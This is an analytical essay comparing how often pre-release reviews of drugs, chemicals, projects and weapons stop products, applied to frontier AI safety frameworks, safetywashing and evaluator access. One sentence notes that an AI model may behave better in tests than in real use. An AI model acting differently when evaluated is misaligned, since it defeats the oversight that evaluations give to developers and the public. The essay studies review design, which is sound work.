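# How often review before release stops a technology, and what this implies for frontier AI evaluations

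## What review before release is, and what counts as stopping a product

Pre-deployment review is an examination of a product or project that is meant to be complete before anyone sells, builds or uses it. Governments review medicines, industrial chemicals, large construction projects and weapons this way. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have also published rules for testing their own products before release. Formal refusals are uncommon in most of these kinds of review.

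A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. The reviewer may be weak, and the review may serve mainly to reassure the public about products that would have been released anyway. But a very strict reviewer could also refuse almost nothing, because developers who expect a refusal may drop or redesign a product before submitting it (an effect known as deterrence). Review may also mostly delay products and rarely stop them. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what each reviewer has the power to do and what happens to products that neither pass nor fail.

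### Four kinds of review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The act's section on *New drugs*, in govinfo's edition, bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval. The company must file full reports of the studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness. FDA must refuse the drug if tests show that it is unsafe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. The applicant therefore bears the burden of proof. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates the drug, and its committee has up to 210 days, not counting pauses, to give an opinion. The European Commission then has 67 days to decide, according to EUPATI's *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*, a course for patients. The governing law is still *Regulation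 (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), on EUR-Lex. Its successor enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of the new provisions apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires manufacturers of new industrial chemicals to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before production starts. Under the text on govinfo, EPA must then find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it is not likely to present one, or that the agency has too little information or expects too much exposure to allow it without limits. The notice need only contain what the company knows or can reasonably find out, so companies ordinarily don't have to run new toxicity tests before filing. The EU's equivalent is REACH, a 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation,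 authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), supplying more data at higher tonnages. ECHA checks that the registration file is complete but does not approve the substance. Under other parts of REACH, regulators can stop a chemical through restrictions or through a separate authorisation procedure for substances of very high concern.

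Environmental impact assessment covers roads, dams, mines, power lines and similar projects. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, before a federal agency builds, funds or permits a project likely to have significant environmental effects, it must write a detailed statement of those effects. In the EU, under Directive 2011/92/EU, the developer writes the report and the authority that grants consent must take it into account. The assessment informs a decision that other laws govern. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the American act prescribes a procedure but not a result, so an agency may still approve a project after disclosing that it would cause serious harm.

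Weapons reviews rest on Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer therefore works for the same government that wants the weapon. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the duty broadly, to cover weapons that a State buys off the shelf, older weapons that it modifies, and how soldiers will use them. The State must consider normal or expected use but need not foresee every misuse. The treaty prescribes no review procedure, and in 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of States that had one.

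### Who decides, and what silence means

Legally, these reviews differ most in their default rule, which sets what the applicant may do if the reviewer doesn't answer.

| Review | Who decides | Who produces the evidence | Who pays | Default rule | Does a refusal bind? | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | FDA | Applicant | Applicant's fees and public funds | No sale | Yes | Federal appeals court |
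| EU drug approval | European Commission, on EMA's opinion | Applicant | Applicant's fees and EU budget | No sale | Yes | EU courts |
| US new chemicals (TSCA) | EPA | Manufacturer, from what it knows or can reasonably find out; EPA can demand tests | Manufacturer's fees and public funds | No manufacture | Yes | Federal appeals court |
| EU chemicals: REACH registration | ECHA, on completeness only | Manufacturer or importer | Registrant's fees and EU budget | Manufacture may start after three weeks | Yes, until the file is complete | ECHA's Board of Appeal, then EU courts |
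| EU chemicals: REACH authorisation | European Commission | Applicant | Applicant's fees and EU budget | Use ends on a set date, unless a timely application is pending | Yes | EU courts |
| Environmental impact assessment | The agency or authority that permits the project | US: the agency, often with the developer; EU: the developer | Agency or developer | No permit until the assessment is finished | The assessment alone cannot refuse | Courts can send a defective assessment back |
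| Weapons review (Article 36) | The State that wants the weapon | Its armed forces and the manufacturer | The State | The treaty sets none | Depends on national rules | Depends on national rules; no international appeal |

Even a single agency can have opposite defaults for applications it has not answered. FDA has 180 days to answer an application to sell a drug, and a company that hears nothing still cannot sell it. But a trial of the same drug on people may begin 30 days after FDA receives the plans, unless FDA imposes a "clinical hold", an order that forbids the trial until FDA lifts it. In the United States, a company cannot manufacture a new chemical until EPA has made a decision, though before 2016 it could go ahead if EPA did not respond. If EPA misses its deadline, it must still decide, and it must normally refund the company's fee.

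How closely a count of refusals matches the number of products stopped depends on what happens if reviewers do nothing. If a product can't be released without approval, reviewers with doubts can withhold approval until the company brings better data or gives up, so they seldom need to refuse formally. Recorded objections should be closer to the full number of stopped products when a product goes ahead unless reviewers act.

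Companies help pay for the review of their own drugs. FDA charges a fee on certain drug applications under a law that Congress must renew every five years, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. If FDA refuses a drug, the company can go to a federal appeals court. The court can overturn the refusal, but it does not repeat the scientific review and must accept FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

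### The possible outcomes

Clearance is permission to go ahead as proposed. Conditional clearance is permission with binding limits on design, use, volume or customers. The EPA gives it when it lets a company make a chemical only if the company complies with an order. For a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, the ICRC recommends that the reviewer attach conditions for the armed forces to write into their rules of engagement. In a hold, the developer postpones or narrows a release because of a review but still intends to release. In a withdrawal, the applicant takes the application back before a decision. A refusal is a formal decision that the product may not go ahead.

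Removal after release happens when new evidence turns up against a product already in use. US drug law calls this "withdrawal of approval", which is easy to confuse with an applicant's own withdrawal. FDA can remove a drug after a hearing, and the Secretary of Health can suspend an approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health. Removal is often a sign of a wrong clearance, in which the review let a harmful product through. The opposite mistake, a wrong refusal, stops or delays a beneficial product and is harder to see because nobody gets to use it.

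Agencies do not sort their cases into these categories. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, FDA first decides within 60 days whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. If FDA declines to file an application because it is incomplete, the company can still have it reviewed "over protest". At the end of the review, FDA sends either an approval or a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies it found. The company may then fix them and resubmit, withdraw with the right to apply again, or ask for an opportunity for a hearing. Only the request for a hearing can lead to a formal refusal. If the company does nothing for a year, FDA may treat this as a request to withdraw. A drug that FDA has fully reviewed and found deficient can therefore be withdrawn without being counted as a refusal.

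The labels also change over time. FDA used to send "approvable" and "not approvable" letters, but a rule published on govinfo replaced both with the complete response letter. Comparisons between the periods before and after that change therefore can't distinguish drugs that were nearly ready from those that were not.

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* combines refusals and holds in one group, for chemicals that the agency does "not allow" on the market. The group includes chemicals that are prohibited outright and chemicals that must wait for further tests, which are on hold at least if the company intends to do the tests. EPA also counts withdrawn notices as completed cases, and it separately counts exemptions from the full review, such as those for chemicals made in small volumes. Applications for exemption make up over half of each year's submissions, so a figure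 for "new chemicals" depends heavily on whether it includes them.

A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of completed reviews, so interpreting it requires knowing which reviews were counted. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications in a year. It returns 20 as incomplete. Companies withdraw 30 after reviewers raise objections, and 10 are still on hold in December. The agency clears 36, 12 of them with conditions, and refuses 4. It therefore refused 10% of the 40 applications it decided. If withdrawals count as completed reviews, as they do at EPA, the rate drops to 4 in 70, or 5.7%. The agency refused 4% of all the applications it received. Now suppose companies had also considered another 100 products but dropped them for fear of a refusal. The agency would have formally refused only 2% of the 200 candidates, although fear of refusal stopped half of them.

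The numerator also depends on what counts as stopping a product. Counting withdrawals as well as refusals gives 34 in 70, nearly half. That figure probably overstates the reviewers' part in most real cases, because companies also withdraw when they run out of money or see the market shrink, and they seldom have to explain why.

### AI evaluations and frontier safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. An evaluation is a test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes several ways to test for dangerous capabilities. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe enough. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology questions,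 for example, it probably adds no biological risk. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer can ask experts which skill novices lack to build a weapon, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies it. The most demanding method is to simulate much of the threat. Novices attempt a harmless version of the steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. All of these methods produce evidence about risk, but someone must still decide how to act on it.

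A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which evaluation results call for which safeguards, or for a hold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most define capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards against theft and misuse, and nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting a planned deployment. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk. In the terms used for older reviews, this is a hold that ends in conditional clearance.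 The developer produces much of the evidence and decides when the hold ends. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, but lets them define the thresholds.

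## The case that review mainly legitimises what would ship anyway

A developer that sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides when a hold ends can usually arrange to pass. Critics of older kinds of review similarly argue that review mostly provides legitimation, the public acceptance a product gains from going through a review, whether or not the review could have stopped it. They argue that ordinary incentives are enough to turn a review into a formality, even if no one is corrupt.

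### Late reviews and dependent reviewers

Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, looked back on more than twenty years of practice and found that developers often assessed a project's impact only after making the important decisions, and sometimes after starting construction. Developers have little reason to pay for a long study before they know that a project is likely to get funding. But by then they have spent money on the design, and the officials in charge have become attached to the plan. The assessment can still suggest ways to reduce the harm, which was its most common benefit. However, few countries required developers to act on the suggestions, and hardly anyone checked whether they had. Ortolano and Shepherd relied mainly on case studies, because few people had studied the effects of assessment systematically.

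The applicant usually supplies the evidence as well. In impact assessments, predictions were often too vague to test later, and the reports gave too little detail about their mathematical models for outsiders to trace the errors.

Theories of regulatory capture explain why a reviewer might accept this. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company has a lot at stake in a single decision and can afford lobbyists and experts, while each member of the public has little at stake and may never hear of the case. A reviewer can also depend on the applicant in milder ways, such as for part of its funding through fees or for cooperation in getting data.

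When governments review their own projects, the pressure comes from within government. In Australia's federal programme, the minister who proposed a project also decided whether it needed a full assessment. Between 1975 and 1985, fewer than ten projects a year got one, about 4% of the proposals that counted as significant. In Rio de Janeiro, the state's environmental agency gave in to political pressure and exempted a new airport highway from assessment. Ortolano and Shepherd add that the project was rushed partly so that the road would open in time for the United Nations' 1992 conference on environment and development.

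### What a company gains from an empty review

Even a weak review can benefit a company, which can advertise it to customers and cite it in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device bars many state-law suits over the device's safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court declined to give a drug maker similar protection.

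The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies get this kind of protection from procedures they design themselves. American civil-rights law forbids discrimination at work but gives employers little guidance on how to prevent it. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies and setting up complaint procedures, many of which changed little. This is symbolic compliance, which signals respect for a law without doing much to achieve its purpose. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that companies were first to treat these policies and procedures as signs of compliance, and that judges later did the same. They call this "legal endogeneity", because companies end up shaping the law that is supposed to govern them.

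*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) took a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, recorded whether the judge had relied on a company policy without asking if it worked, and measured how this affected who won. In one case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her, and the company's procedure required her to report it to that same supervisor. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

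Each policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For policies that the judge had examined and found adequate, the drop was about 70%. Policies accepted without scrutiny therefore protected the employer almost as well as those the judge had examined and approved, and judges accepted nearly twice as many policies without scrutiny as they did after examining them.

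Judges may have cited the policies to justify rulings they had reached for other reasons, and Krieger and colleagues could not rule this out. But they found an effect of about the same size in a subset of cases where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour, so many judges were probably drawing them without realising it. A complaint procedure also differs greatly from a pre-deployment review. The study is most useful as evidence of how outsiders respond to a company's procedures. Federal judges often gave a company credit simply for having a procedure, even with the details in front of them, and customers and legislators who hear that a product "passed review" usually know much less.

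### Safetywashing

In AI, this criticism is often called "safetywashing", after "greenwashing". The forum post *Beware safety-washing* applies the term to organisations that showcase safety work but do too little about the harm they cause. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses it more narrowly, for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" tested whether the safety benchmarks of the time let companies present general capability gains as safety progress. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. One benchmark for alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench, uses language models to grade answers to 80 conversational questions. Its correlation with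 capability was 78.7%, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% among the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

This matters less for release decisions than it may seem, because frontier safety frameworks rely largely on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a more capable model is more likely to fail. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the term more broadly, for any case where current evaluations systematically overestimate a language model's safety.

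Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, focus more on who designs the tests and how companies use the results. The companies that sell AI also design and promote many of the evaluations, and they can use the same result in marketing and in arguments about regulation. Abdu and Jacobs object in particular to describing evaluations as if they were technical standards. A standard is an agreed procedure that experts develop together and a recognised body usually approves. Borrowing this language gives authority to the companies' own experts and takes decisions about which systems are safe enough to use out of ordinary politics.

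### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

The same suspicion divided people working on AI risk in autumn 2023, when the first frontier safety frameworks appeared under the name "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined these as policies that state when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. Supporters saw this as a conditional pause, in which a developer would stop when its tests reached a limit and resume once its safeguards caught up. They also thought governments could later write the rules into law. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post from that debate, argued that even preliminary policies made a pause more likely, though they could not replace regulation. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

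Opponents saw the policies as a licence to continue. Control AI, an advocacy group formed that October to campaign around the British government's AI Safety Summit, called them "ostensibly cautious" in its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*. It said that they would let companies build more powerful models "without limits or guardrails". Jack Stilgoe, writing in the week of the summit, was less hostile to planning for risks in advance, but he doubted that companies would do it honestly. He argued in *Figuring on Biggering* that the people building AI may be the worst placed to assess its risks, because all their incentives favour putting the assessment off.

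The forum post *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* made a more detailed attack. It objected that the name assumes the company will scale before anyone has run the safety test. It also objected that the policies never stated an acceptable level of risk as a number. Anthropic's policy called one dangerous outcome "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The post was harshest about what it called the "white knight clause", which allows a company to press ahead with a dangerous system if it fears that less careful rivals will get there first. It pointed out that every developer thinks of itself as one of the good ones.

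A supporter replied in the comments that he agreed the policies were insufficient, and that hardly anyone disputed this. He thought the real disagreement was over whether weak rules now would make stronger rules easier to pass later.

Anthropic wrote that its original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version without that commitment. The company argued that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. It also said the old rules had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

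Williams and Freund came to accept much of this reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they add that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". But many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

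The opponents of 2023 were largely right about the pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it became inconvenient, for much the same reason that the "white knight clause" had provided for. But the policy did produce conditions on release, even though its threat to stop a release was weak. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had built under the earlier versions, and it promised to maintain them for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

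Conditions on release can also fail to constrain a developer. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a model without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI has no robust way to test for that ability, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

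### Outside reviewers

Outside evaluators also depend on the developers whose models they test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release. They often share one connection with a cap on its use, so they run out of capacity before they can finish a large test. The developers also control what evaluators examine and publish, according to a 2026 forum post, *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*. The post estimates a 10% chance that any leading developer will, within a year, give up its right to approve outside evaluators' publications.

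In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory review before release but warns that if the government licenses private auditors and AI companies pay them, badly designed rules could turn them into "rubber stamps for industry". A public reviewer would avoid that conflict of interest, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic assessment. Under the voluntary system he describes, a company can also stop submitting its models.

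### Why approval needs the possibility of refusal

The best reply is that a review can both legitimise products and constrain them. Suppose that one in ten products submitted to a reviewer is harmful. If the reviewer clears everything, a cleared product is as likely to be harmful as an unreviewed one, and a sensible customer should ignore the approval. If the reviewer stops 80% of the harmful products and 5% of the safe ones, only about 2% of the cleared products are harmful. Customers then have reason to value approval, and companies that want it must take the reviewer seriously. Sexton similarly thinks that vetting an AI model has value only if someone has really judged the model safe on the evidence.

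The critics' own sources provide some support for this. Ortolano and Shepherd cite a Dutch evaluation that listed both the withdrawal of unsound projects and the legitimation of sound ones as benefits of the same system. They also report that developers took assessment more seriously where an environmental agency, or citizens going to court, could block a project. Krieger and colleagues note that many anti-discrimination measures achieved little, but that agreements with hiring targets brought more women and minorities into management when the government enforced them.

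However, the reply assumes that the audience can tell a demanding review from an empty one. The judges in the employment cases often did not try to make that distinction. If customers, courts and legislators give credit for any review, a company can get the benefits of approval without seriously risking refusal. This could last until a visible failure makes people look at how the review works.

If the critics are right, refusals would be rare, even counting applications that companies withdrew because of a reviewer's objections. That alone would prove little, since deterrence also keeps refusals rare. It would be stronger evidence if reviewers attached conditions that demanded little of applicants, such as doing what they already planned, and seldom checked whether they complied. Reviewers would also leave clearances in place despite evidence of harm, because removing a product from the market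 casts doubt on their earlier decision.

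## The case that review stops products before anyone has to refuse them

The argument that deterrence keeps refusals rare owes much to Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who studies FDA. Most regulators can act against a product only once it is on sale, for example by seizing stock or fining the seller, but FDA can keep a drug off the market altogether. As Carpenter (2007) argues in *Reputation and Power*, this gives the agency much more influence than its resources would suggest. Drug companies make more money in the United States than anywhere else, so even foreign companies have to take FDA's requirements into account. Carpenter thinks the agency also relies on its reputation, which "inspires praise and fear", to influence what companies do.

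Companies also know that they will have to deal with FDA again. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that a drug company earns most from its newest drugs, partly because of patents, so its profits depend on approvals it has yet to get. A company that impresses the agency has a better chance of approval and can expect a faster decision.

FDA seems to have less influence once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. The agency can no longer withhold approval by then, which probably explains part of the shortfall. But follow-up studies may also be harder to finish, because patients can get the drug without joining a trial.

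### The decision to apply

Economists treat an application as a bet. A developer that wants to make money applies if the chance of approval times the value of approval is greater than the cost of applying:

p × V > C

Suppose a developer estimates that its product has a probability p of being approved. It would make a profit of V from the approved product, and it still has to spend C to get a decision, including the cost of tests. Applying is financially worthwhile only if p is greater than C/V.

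Suppose developers have 100 products, of which 70 are good and 30 are harmful. Approval is worth 100 and applying costs 20, so applying is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is at least 20%. A strict reviewer approves 95% of good products and 10% of harmful ones. Developers who know which kind they have therefore submit only the 70 good products. The reviewer refuses 5% of these, or 3.5 on average. Including the 30 harmful products that were never submitted, 33.5 of the original 100 never ship.

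A lenient reviewer approves 95% of products, whether or not they are harmful. Developers now have reason to submit even harmful products, so they submit all 100. The reviewer refuses 5, so the refusal rate is again 5%, but this time those 5 are the only products stopped.

If developers can't tell good products from harmful ones, any given product has a 69.5% chance of approval with the strict reviewer, so developers submit all 100 and the reviewer refuses 30.5. The reviewer's standards haven't changed and slightly fewer products are stopped, yet the refusal rate is six times as high. The same thing happens if developers can tell the difference but approval is worth 250. A 10% chance of approval is then worth 25, so applying with a harmful product is profitable.

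| Reviewer | What developers know | Value of approval | Submitted | Refused | Refusal rate | Never ship | Harmful products released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Which products are harmful | 100 | 70 | 3.5 | 5% | 33.5 | 0 |
| Lenient | Which products are harmful | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 | 28.5 |
| Strict | Only the overall proportions | 100 | 100 | 30.5 | 30.5% | 30.5 | 3 |
| Strict | Which products are harmful | 250 | 100 | 30.5 | 30.5% | 30.5 | 3 |

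A reviewer that refuses 5% of applications could therefore be keeping every harmful product off the market or letting nearly all of them through. To tell which, we need to know what developers did before they applied.

### When the prize is too large

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how deterrence can fail in drug approval. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million from a trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million and runs the trial. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

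The regulator in this example would refuse about 91% of applications when approval is worth $1 billion, compared with 20% when companies submit only effective drugs. So a high refusal rate can mean that review no longer deters companies from submitting bad products, and that the regulator is approving many bad products as well as refusing them.

A stricter test would restore deterrence. If ineffective drugs had only a 0.5% chance of approval, and approval were worth $1 billion, a company could expect to earn only $5 million from a trial that cost it $10 million. Bates and colleagues propose a more flexible solution, a form of conditional clearance in which the regulator limits how much a company can earn from a drug according to the strength of the evidence, so that no company can expect to profit from an ineffective drug. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*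 (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the trial results determine how widely a company may market its drug.

Strict tests also discourage companies with good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that know how effective their drugs are and decide how many patients to test. Companies don't apply if their drugs fall below a certain level of effectiveness, and a stricter standard raises that level. It can rise above the effectiveness of existing treatments, and companies then drop drugs that would have been an improvement. Hossain and colleagues count these as errors by the regulator, even though the regulator never sees the drugs. The risk is greatest for drugs that bring in little revenue, such as those for rare diseases.

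Hossain and colleagues also find that a company whose drug is worse than existing treatments would run the smallest trial allowed, if it applied at all. A small trial costs less and gives a bad drug a better chance of looking good by luck. A minimum trial size can therefore deter applications for bad drugs even if the standard of proof stays the same.

### Giving up during development

Developers often don't know whether a product is good until they test it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this testing as a gradual process. The company and the regulator start with the same estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company pays for research, everyone sees the results, and the estimate goes up or down. If the estimate reaches the regulator's standard, the company applies for approval. If it falls far enough, the company gives up, because further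 research would cost more than the remaining chance of approval is worth.

If both sides play their best strategies in this model, even a very strict regulator never refuses anything, because companies apply only with products that have met the standard and abandon the rest.

A stricter standard makes companies give up sooner, because they would need more research to reach it and so are less willing to continue after bad results. Suppose 100 products each have a 50% chance of being good. The regulator approves a product once its estimated chance of being good reaches 80%, and companies give up when the estimate falls to 20%. The final estimates must still average 50%, so half of the products reach the standard and companies abandon the other half. Of the 50 approved products, 10 are harmful, and of the 50 abandoned products, 10 are good.

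Now suppose that the regulator raises the standard to 95% and companies respond by giving up at 30%. Only about 31 products reach the market, and one or two of them are harmful. But companies abandon about 21 good products, twice as many as before. The regulator refuses no products in either case, so a count of refusals would not show the difference.

Henry and Ottaviani conclude that companies give up earlier than is best for society whenever research is costly, and that a higher approval standard makes this worse. A regulator that cares only about patients and can commit to a standard in advance should therefore choose a lower one than it otherwise would. But a regulator that also counts the cost of research may do better to set the standard so high that companies with unpromising products don't start research.

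Henry and Ottaviani compare this with the FDA's decision on whether a company may begin human trials. The FDA received 1,410 applications in 2013, put 8.9% of them on hold, and later authorised about half of those. These figures would not include companies that never applied because they expected a hold.

### What the drug data can show

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) combines a model of this kind with data on the FDA's decisions. In the model, the company starts out knowing more about the product than the regulator, though neither is certain of its quality. The company can submit the product, run another experiment or withdraw. The regulator sees the experiments' results, but not what the company believed beforehand.

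Because companies know things about their products that the regulator doesn't, it can deter them from submitting the worst ones but can't reliably screen out those just below its standard. If it approved every application with a fairly good record, companies with slightly substandard products would apply too, but refusing all such applications would mean losing the good products. In many cases its best strategy is to refuse some of these applications, just often enough that companies with substandard products gain nothing by applying. It still approves some bad products and refuses some good ones. We should therefore expect even a strict reviewer to refuse some borderline products, if developers know things that it doesn't.

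The model also predicts, surprisingly, that making applications cheaper leads to fewer wrong clearances. When applying is expensive, the regulator takes an application as a sign that the company is confident, and so approves more readily.

Carpenter and Ting tested this using the 1992 law that introduced FDA's fees for drug applications. The agency used the fees to hire reviewers and decide faster. An extra month on the market was worth far more to a company than the fee, so Carpenter and Ting treated the law as a cut in the cost of applying. They counted an approval as a likely mistake if the drug never reached the market in five or more other highly developed countries. By this measure, faster approval was associated with fewer mistakes. It was also associated with fewer mistakes when they instead counted drugs that such a country later removed from its market, but that result could easily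 have been due to chance.

Carpenter and Ting warn that other changes over the same years, such as better technology for detecting a drug's hazards before approval, could explain the result. Companies may also have had commercial reasons for not selling a drug abroad.

This is some evidence that the cost of applying affects the quality of the drugs the FDA approves, but it doesn't measure deterrence. The statistical analysis covers only approved drugs, whereas deterrence would affect drugs that companies never submitted. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials and had reliable records, companies submitted only 2,789, or 16.7%. The rest were abandoned or unresolved, but many drugs fail in development for reasons unrelated to the regulator.

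### Telling deterrence from a toothless review

The deterrence argument's weakness is that it can be used to defend any reviewer. Even if an agency has never refused anything, its defenders can say that developers were too afraid to submit bad products. Carpenter acknowledges that his own claims about FDA's power are "at times counterfactual", since they compare the agency with what it might have been. Such claims may be true, but they need consequences that someone could check.

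The submission rule can be used to check whether deterrence is plausible. Developers must have some idea of what is wrong with their product, expect the reviewer to find it, and lose something by failing. If a review costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, applying is worthwhile whenever the chance of approval is above 0.1%. A strict reviewer in that position should receive many bad applications and refuse most of them. If it refuses almost nothing, either it is lenient, or developers have few bad products, or a refusal harms them in some other way, such as by damaging their reputation. Defenders of the review who credit deterrence should be able to say what that other harm is.

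Withdrawals are the easiest evidence to find. If a company withdraws its application soon after reviewers raise a serious objection, the objection was probably the reason, especially if the company still has money and the market hasn't changed. But withdrawals only cover products that someone submitted, so they miss those that review deterred companies from submitting at all.

Redesigns can show more if there is a record of what the developer planned before hearing from the reviewer. They are better evidence of deterrence when developers give up sales or performance, since even a weak reviewer can get developers to make changes they don't mind making. Redesigns are harder to trace when the advice is informal, like the early warnings that reviewers give Dutch weapons buyers.

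Abandoned projects are the hardest to count, because developers have little reason to announce them. Internal documents sometimes record why a project was dropped, but managers may blame a regulator for a product that was failing anyway. If a company sells a product abroad, where the review doesn't apply, but never submits it at home, the review may well have deterred the company. This wouldn't show that the product was harmful, since reviews also deter developers with good products.

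Rule changes offer a more direct test. In the example of the 100 products, replacing the lenient reviewer with the strict one cuts applications from 100 to 70, while the refusal rate is 5% both before and after. In between, the refusal rate could rise to as much as 30.5% before falling back to 5%, because some developers will have already paid for their applications when the rule changes and lose nothing by waiting for a decision. A burst of refusals followed by a lasting drop in applications would be good evidence of deterrence. If the new rule is no stricter in practice, neither should happen.

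In 2016, American chemicals law changed so that companies could no longer go ahead when EPA failed to respond, which offers a chance to make this kind of comparison. As with the 1992 drug law, the difficulty is that other things changed at the same time, so it helps to have a group of similar products that the new rule doesn't cover.

The rate of harm after release can also help distinguish a strict reviewer from a lenient one. In the example, when developers know whether their products are harmful, none of the products that the strict reviewer clears are harmful, compared with 30% of those that the lenient reviewer clears. In practice, the rate depends on how one measures harm. Carpenter and Ting used a report by Congress's auditors on drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, and half of the 196 drugs in their sample later needed serious changes to their labels. But of 1,071 drugs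 that the FDA approved from 1984 onwards, only 6.1% were later taken off the market in at least one highly developed country. A low rate of harm is also weak evidence of strict review if developers had few harmful products to begin with, because even a useless reviewer would have a good record.

Review may be a weaker deterrent for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs and doubt that frontier AI met them in 2024. FDA knows which drugs companies are testing because a company must notify it before starting human trials. Researchers also have established ways to measure many of the drugs' risks. An AI developer may be able to train a model without telling a regulator, and the model may behave better in tests than it does in use. Other companies can also modify a model after its approval. An abandoned drug usually does no harm, but someone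 could steal and use an AI model that its developer decided not to release.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems are necessarily permanent. For example, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it from the use of large data centres. But where developers can avoid a review, or expect its tests to miss a product's flaws, the review gives them little reason to drop the product in advance. Showing that the review deters them would then require direct evidence, such as a model that a developer abandoned or changed because it expected the model to fail the review.

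## The case that the main effect of review is delay

On the third view of why refusals are rare, review mainly delays products, good and bad alike. A product that is never refused can still be released years late, and some good products are abandoned during the wait.

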